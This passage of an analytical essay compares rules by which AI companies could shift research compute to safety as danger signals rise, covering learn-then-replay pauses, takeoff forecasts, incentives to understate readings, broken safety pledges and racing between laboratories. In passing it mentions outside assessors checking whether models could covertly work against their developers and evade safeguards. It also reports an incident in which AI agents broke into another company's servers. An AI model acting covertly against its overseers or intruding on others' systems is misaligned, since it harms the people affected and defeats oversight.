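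Stopping capability research as well would give more time, but safety research would still need much of it. Gan considers a ceiling of about 4.9 percent a month on the total hazard from three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.84 times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.94 months, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months from the start of the takeoff period.

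A laboratory that reached month 15 at full speed would already have about a third of the necessary knowledge. Even if it then used all its compute for safety research, it would need nearly 12 months to acquire the rest. To finish in the three months remaining, safety research would have to be at least four times as productive as Gan assumes. Automation might raise productivity that much, but the evidence from Chen and colleagues covers only one kind of safety work.

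A very late pause can increase the risk, because the laboratory keeps operating a dangerous model while it learns. In Gan's scenario, a pause stops being worthwhile at month 16.7 if the research compute moves to safety, and at month 15.9 if the safety share stays at 5 percent. If the trigger went off later, the laboratory would also have to withdraw or restrict the model.

### Learn-then-replay

Gan also describes a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the laboratory does much of its safety research before advancing capability. For the first 12 months of the takeoff period, the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety research. It then follows the capability path it would have taken at full speed, but one year later.

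This works because compute keeps growing during the wait. After a year, the laboratory has four times as much, so it can match its original research pace with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50. The other 87.5 percent can go to safety research until the takeoff period ends in month 30.

The policy meets the ceiling without delaying any capability by more than a year if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. No policy can do this if the figure is below 0.57. At 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

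In this version, customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version needs only 7.5 months of learning at the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

A real company would probably struggle to follow the strict version. In the model, compute grows whatever the laboratory does, but a company without customers would have trouble paying for it. The policy also works only if knowledge gained on early models helps protect later ones. When Gan assumes that half of this knowledge is lost as capability rises, the policy needs higher productivity than he originally estimated.

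But better safety research later isn't a strong reason to wait. Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month safety pause. Starting immediately is best even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. If half the early knowledge is also lost, the best starting date moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points more than starting immediately.

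Learn-then-replay is an extreme threshold trigger that acts at the start of takeoff. It raises the safety share of research compute to 100 percent, then lowers it to 87.5 percent and keeps it there. This avoids most of the problems of starting late, provided the company recognises the start of takeoff when it happens.

### Takeoff forecasts

Forecasts of that start changed a lot during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at software engineering that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

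*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish of the group, previously gave a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that the takeoff period will end before 2028 with the arrival of AI that can automate all white-collar work.

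The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR found no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, according to The Indian Express. But METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, as McCandlish notes in ETV Bharat.

Not everyone accepts such an early date. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and warns against plans that fail if progress takes longer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is more sceptical. Using company data on real work, it estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmarks imply tasks more than 30 times as long. It also finds that the task length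 at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted, and cites an economic analysis that attributes much of the recent acceleration to higher spending.

The data on real work are a good reason to doubt that benchmark trends carry over directly to research, but they are less reassuring about lead time if growth is fast. Even a 100-fold gap closes in less than two years if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and in just under four years if it is 7 months.

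With a delay of 8 months, a company that expects the danger in mid-2027 should have acted around the start of November 2026. If it expects the danger at the end of 2027, it has until the end of April 2027. If it expects the danger in 2030, it has more than two years. A company that set its trigger using the old forecasts could already be behind schedule under the new ones. With a gradual schedule, it would already have some extra safety work under way, but only if the schedule's signal had started to rise before the forecasts changed.

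### Which rule delivers in time

We can compare the rules with all four delays included by counting the extra safety work that produces usable results before the signal reaches 60. The table gives this work in point-months. It subtracts three months for measurement and decision and two for research, and uses a τ of 3 months for reallocation.

| Signal's rise per month | Doubling time | Rule B, starting at 30 | Jump of 35 points at 45 | Jump of 10.5 points at 30 | Jump of 35 points at 30 |
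|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12 months | 173 | 249 | 231 | 770 |
| 2 points | 6 months | 40 | 28 | 75 | 249 |
| 3 points | 4 months | 10 | 0 | 27 | 90 |
| 5 points | 2.4 months | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 6 points | 2 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule B does better than the trigger at 45 when the signal doubles faster than about every seven months. With slower growth, the trigger's larger jump has time to produce results. At a doubling time of four months or less, all of the trigger's results come too late.

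But Rule B has an advantage because it starts early, not because it rises gradually. The jump of 10.5 points at 30 has the same amount of planned work as Rule B before the signal reaches 60, and it delivers more at every growth rate except the fastest, where all the rules fail. A full jump at 30 delivers even more.

The main reason to prefer a gradual start is that the early signal may be misleading. If the signal stalls at 40, Rule B takes up 7 points of the company's research compute, the small jump 10.5 and the full jump 35. A company that is fairly sure the signal will keep rising quickly should choose an early jump. If it is unsure, it can start gradually and accept less safety work if the signal does rise quickly.

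A rule may be better than another and still be too slow. Suppose a usable safeguard takes 100 point-months of extra work. Rule B is then fast enough only if the signal takes about nine months or more to double. The full jump at 30 is fast enough if the doubling time is at least just over four months. On the 3.5-month trend, even that is too late, and the jump would have to come at about 24.

If neither rule is fast enough, the company can try to shorten the delay. At a doubling time of four months, cutting the time for measurement and decision from three months to one raises Rule B's usable work from 10 to 24 point-months. The company can also slow capability research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, halving the compute for capability research from the start lengthens Gan's takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months, because compute keeps growing.

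A higher floor avoids the delay. Raising the floor from 5 to 12 percent one year before the signal starts to climb adds 84 point-months of safety work, however fast the signal rises afterwards.

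## Incentives near a threshold and the durability of commitments

All of these comparisons assume that the company measures its signal honestly and follows its rule. But a higher reading leaves the company less compute for capability research, so it has a reason to keep the reading low, and to drop the rule if it would take away too much compute.

### Notches and kinks

Tax economists distinguish two kinds of threshold. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) describes a kink as a point where the marginal tax rate jumps, and a notch as a point where the total tax owed jumps.

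Suppose the tax rate is 5 percent on incomes up to 500,000 rupees and 7.5 percent above that. If the higher rate applies only to the part above 500,000, the threshold is a kink. People keep 92.5 percent of each extra rupee instead of 95 percent, so they always take home more by earning more. If the higher rate applies to the whole income, the threshold is a notch. Someone who earns exactly 500,000 keeps 475,000, and would need to earn about 513,500 to keep as much at the higher rate. Anyone who earns between those amounts would keep more by earning exactly 500,000.

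Rule A has a notch at 60. When the signal moves from 59 to 60, capability research falls from 95 to 60 percent of research compute, a cut of 37 percent. Rule B has only kinks, at 30 and 80. Under Rule B, the same move reduces capability research by 0.7 percentage points, which is less than 1 percent of its compute.

Suppose stronger models bring in so much revenue that one more point of signal is worth 2 points of research compute to the company. Under Rule A, the company loses 35 points of compute when it crosses the threshold, and the signal must rise another 17.5 points to make up for the loss. The company would therefore rather be just below 60 than anywhere between 60 and 77.5. Under Rule B, it loses 0.7 points of compute for each point of signal but gains the equivalent of 2, so it never has a reason to stop. If a point of signal were worth only 0.4 points of compute, the company would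 stop just below 60 under Rule A and at 30 under Rule B. The kink at 30 in Rule B stops a company only if it values a point of signal at less than 0.7 points of compute.

Stopping at 59, just below the threshold, is harmless if the company does it by holding back its AI systems, and may be what the rule's designers wanted. If the company only keeps the reading down, the danger keeps growing while the signal stays at 59. Keeping the reading down will often be easier than holding back the systems, because the signal is only an indirect measure of danger.

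### Hurrying and disputing the reading

A company that expects to cross the threshold soon has a reason to finish training runs first. A run that takes two months with 95 percent of research compute takes almost 3.2 months with 60 percent, so finishing it before the crossing saves about five weeks. Under Rule B, with the signal at 60 and rising by 3 points a month, delaying a two-month run by a month makes it only about two days longer.

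The company also has a reason to dispute a reading of 61 but not one of 59. Suppose readings have a standard deviation of 8 points, as before, and the true signal is 68. A single test under Rule A misses the danger 16 percent of the time. If the company repeats the test after every alarm and uses the lowest result, it misses the danger 29 percent of the time with one repeat and 40 percent with up to two. The company could be acting in good faith each time, since borderline results deserve a second look. Under Rule B, using the lower of two readings every month would reduce the safety share by about 3 percentage points.

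Rule B spreads the temptation to understate the signal over more of the scale but does not remove it. If the company understates its signal by 2 points, Rule A saves it 35 points of compute when the true signal is between 60 and 62, and nothing elsewhere. Rule B saves it 1.4 points at nearly every level between 30 and 80. Added up over the whole scale, the savings are 70 under both rules, for the same reason that the total effect of measurement errors is the same under both.

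But a company that understates its signal risks being exposed by its employees or outsiders. If it considers this risk as bad as losing 5 points of compute, it will not cheat for 1.4 points, but it may well cheat for 35. This favours Rule B. Rule A has the advantage that auditors can examine readings in the high 50s closely and largely ignore the rest, whereas under Rule B a small understatement is equally useful to the company almost anywhere on the ramp.

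OpenAI and Anthropic both declared threshold crossings in 2026 before they had firm proof, the opposite of what these incentives suggest. However, neither declaration automatically took more than a third of the compute away from capability research.

### Behaviour at thresholds elsewhere

The best evidence on notches comes from taxes. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied administrative records from Pakistan, where income tax jumps at several cut-offs. If people respond to a notch, more of them report incomes just below it, and fewer just above it, than in the smooth distribution economists would expect without the notch. Economists use the excess below the cut-off to estimate how many people responded.

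People just above the cut-off would be better off earning less, so nobody would be there if everyone understood the tax and could freely adjust their income. In a later version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching below the cut-offs, but most taxpayers in the range above did not respond. They may not have known about the notch or may have been unable to change their income. An AI company would probably respond more than these taxpayers, because it plans its compute carefully and would know exactly where its threshold was.

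In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, so a firm can avoid them by staying at 49. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) fits an economic model to data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimates that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. If that tax applies to the whole workforce and everyone earns the same, hiring the fiftieth employee costs 1.15 salaries on top of that employee's own. This notch is small compared with Rule A's.

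Kinks also change behaviour. In *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, Waseem studied a Pakistani scheme that taxes companies on turnover instead of profit when their profit rate is low. Many companies bunched at the profit rate where the tax switches, although the switch gave them little reason to alter their real business. Waseem therefore attributes much of the bunching to evasion. He estimates that taxing turnover, which is harder to hide than profit, reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income. This suggests that choosing a signal that is hard to misreport could matter as much for a safety rule as using a smooth formula.

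Training compute is one such signal, and governments have already used it for thresholds. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out that compute is objective, that developers can estimate it before training, and that others can verify it afterwards. California's Senate Bill 1047, as introduced in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The version the governor vetoed also required the compute to cost over $100 million.

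A developer that can estimate its compute in advance can also plan a training run just below the limit. There doesn't seem to be a study of whether developers do this. Such a study would be hard to carry out because there are far fewer frontier training runs than taxpayers, so a gap just above the limit could easily be chance. The incentive to stay below the limit is weaker than under Rule A, since existing compute thresholds mostly trigger reporting and testing.

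### Reducing the temptation

One remedy is a safety margin. If danger begins at 60 and the threshold is at 52, a company that stays at 51 is still 9 points below the danger level. But the margin moves the notch without shrinking it, and it causes more false alarms.

Smaller steps reduce the company's incentive to stop at a threshold. Suppose the company raises the safety share by 7 percentage points each time the signal reaches 52, 56, 60, 64 and 68. The first step cuts capability research from 95 to 88 percent of research compute, or by about 7 percent. If a point of signal is worth 2 points of compute to the company, it makes up for the lost compute once the signal rises 3.5 points. The next step is 4 points away, so the company has much less reason to stop at any of them.

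The company can also spread a single large step over time. If the safety share can rise by at most 2 percentage points a month, capability research loses 12 point-months in the first three months after Rule A's threshold is crossed, instead of 105. This makes the crossing easier to accept, but safety research then grows slowly when the danger may already be present.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way of updating the threshold. A safety rule could likewise use a threshold to trigger an examination, which would determine the new safety share. A company would then gain little by staying just below the threshold, though disputes could shift from the threshold to the examination.

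The simplest remedy for disputed readings is to fix the number of tests before anyone sees a result. If the company always runs two tests and uses their average, it misses a true signal of 68 in 8 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent when it repeats only the tests that raise an alarm.

Outside assessors could make the borderline decision instead of the company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the responsible staff. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run,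 and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for cool-off periods and for disclosing conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results. These matter because an assessor who needs the company's goodwill to keep its access has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

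None of the announced assessments covers how OpenAI divides its research compute, so a rule for the safety share would need an additional audit. The pressure on an assessor would also depend on the rule, because a disagreement of 2 points moves the safety share by 1.4 points under Rule B but can move it by 35 points under Rule A.

### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's 20 percent

A company can report every measurement honestly and still abandon the rule. Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3, published in February 2026, dropped it. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. So when it declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, the policy did not require a pause.

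Some critics conclude that if-then commitments have failed and that campaigners should have pressed for laws that take effect at once, such as liability for harm caused by AI. Defenders reply that there has been little political will to slow AI down in any form, and even less for immediate limits. Both could be right. The pledge broke down because keeping it was a disadvantage in a competitive market, and an immediate limit would have brought the same disadvantage from the start.

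OpenAI's best-known promise was not tied to any signal. In July 2023, it set up the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and committed 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over the following four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to this. The team's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far smaller, and managers routinely refused requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

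According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, nobody could have proved a breach before mid-2026. The 20 percent also applied only to OpenAI's compute "to date", so if total compute doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 level would be only 1.25 percent of the total four years later.

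OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. That summer, five U.S. senators asked the company how it would dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, or what the real percentage would be if it did not. OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also described the work as "safety-related research", a term that may cover much more than the Superalignment team's work.

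Later reporting suggested a larger shortfall. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Constantin (2026) also reports a 20 percent figure in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, but it is for monitoring, not the promised research.

A court may now examine OpenAI's safety promises more generally. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to its new safeguards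 and published reports. The reported allegations don't concern the 20 percent pledge, but a ruling against OpenAI could make companies more careful about what they promise, and they might then keep more of their promises or make fewer.

### Bright lines and gradual rules

The usual argument for a bright line is that people can see when a company breaks it. Anthropic had to rewrite a published policy to remove its pause, and critics noticed at once. The shortfall at OpenAI became public only because former and current insiders spoke to a journalist, ten months after the promise. A clear threshold also helps staff when a manager needs chips for a product launch, because they can defend "we agreed to move at 60" more easily than the last two points of a formula.

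The reply is that a bright line requires the company to give up a large share of compute all at once, when it is most tempted to refuse, whereas a gradual rule never does. With the signal rising by 3 points a month, Rule B moves 2.1 points of research compute each month. Suppose the damage to the company's reputation from breaking the promise would be as bad for it as losing 20 points of compute. The company would break Rule A at the threshold, where keeping it means giving up 35 points, but would have no reason to skip any single month's increase under Rule B. By the time the signal reached 60 under Rule B, the company would also have larger safety teams, who would resist a reversal.

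But the damage from skipping one small increase would probably be small too. A company could put off an increase until after a product launch and still seem to be following the rule. After five months of skipped increases, it would be 10.5 points behind without having openly broken its promise. OpenAI's quarterly budgets show how a promised share can go unmet through ordinary decisions.

The incentive to abandon Rule B also grows as the reading rises. Returning to the base share would free 21 points of research compute at a reading of 60 and 35 points at 80, the same as under Rule A. A gradual rule therefore makes the first steps easier to take but leaves the company with the same incentive to abandon it once the danger is high.

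A company can get much of the advantage of both continuous schedules and threshold triggers by raising its safety share in small, published steps and having an auditor report the actual share each month. Each increase is then small enough to make easily, and each missed increase is visible. The OpenAI pledge had a simple number but no agreed denominator, timetable or audit, so how a company checks its share may matter more for durability than whether the rule is continuous or uses thresholds.

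Companies also restrain themselves without a precise rule. OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back its GPT‑6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Such decisions can be costly and sincere, but outsiders can't predict them or tell when the company has stopped making them.

### One company's restraint in a race

The main threat to any of these promises, as Anthropic's condition about a significant lead suggests, is that rivals may not slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much difference this makes in Gan's takeoff scenario. Each of three laboratories devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety and chooses a constant share for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one wins a commercial prize, and laboratories that finish the takeoff period earlier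 have better odds. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

A month's delay can lower the total hazard because safety knowledge has more time to grow. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ measures how much a head start improves the odds (0.075 a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three racing laboratories, the minimum is about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule delays all of them equally, none falls behind the others and the minimum is r, or 0.25 percent. The racing minimum is 33 times as high because a laboratory that slows down alone counts only a third of the danger it removes and gives its rivals a better chance of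 winning.

Without restraint, all three laboratories put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The table shows the effect of one laboratory cutting its share, and of a common rule requiring all three to make the same cut.

| Restrained laboratory's capability share | Rivals' share | Catastrophe if one slows | Catastrophe if all slow | Share of the common rule's gain |
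|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Most of the gap arises because a laboratory controls only a third of the hazard. If it removed nearly all of that third, the other two thirds would remain, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 61 percent. The chance is somewhat lower in the last row because the rivals also slow down a little. With a smaller prize, small cuts by one laboratory could instead make the others speed up.

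Raising the safety share doesn't solve this if laboratories remain free to choose their speed. When all laboratories must put 25 percent of their compute into safety, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent when the same safety share is combined with a common limit on capability research. More productive safety research also leads laboratories to speed up. If it were 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at the old speed, but only to 66 percent once the laboratories had sped up.

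These figures depend on strong assumptions. Gan chooses the value of κ so that racing laboratories put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, and leaves their income from customers out of the payoff. Lowering the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 percent to 25 percent reduces the ratio of the racing minimum to the common one from 33 to about 7. The laboratories in the model also hold their shares constant, so it can't show whether they would keep a trigger longer than a continuous schedule.

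It suggests that a brief slowdown only slightly reduces a company's chance of winning. Falling one month behind two equally advanced rivals lowers that chance from 33 to about 32 percent, while falling a year behind lowers it to 17 percent. A company could therefore probably honour a short alarm even if its rivals did not, but it would have a strong reason to abandon a rule that kept its safety share high for a year or more.

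Because companies compete, it also matters whose signal sets the share. If every company follows Rule A using its own signal, a leader at 62 has to give safety 40 percent of its research compute while a rival at 58 gives only 5 percent. Under Rule B, the shares are 27.4 and 24.6 percent, so the leader falls behind much less by reporting honestly. Alternatively, the highest reading at any company could set the share for all of them. Under either rule, the leader would then gain no advantage over its rivals by understating its signal. This arrangement would need to bind every company, and each would still gain from breaking it in secret. If companies had to check on each other, a few clear steps would probably be easier to verify than a share that changed every month.
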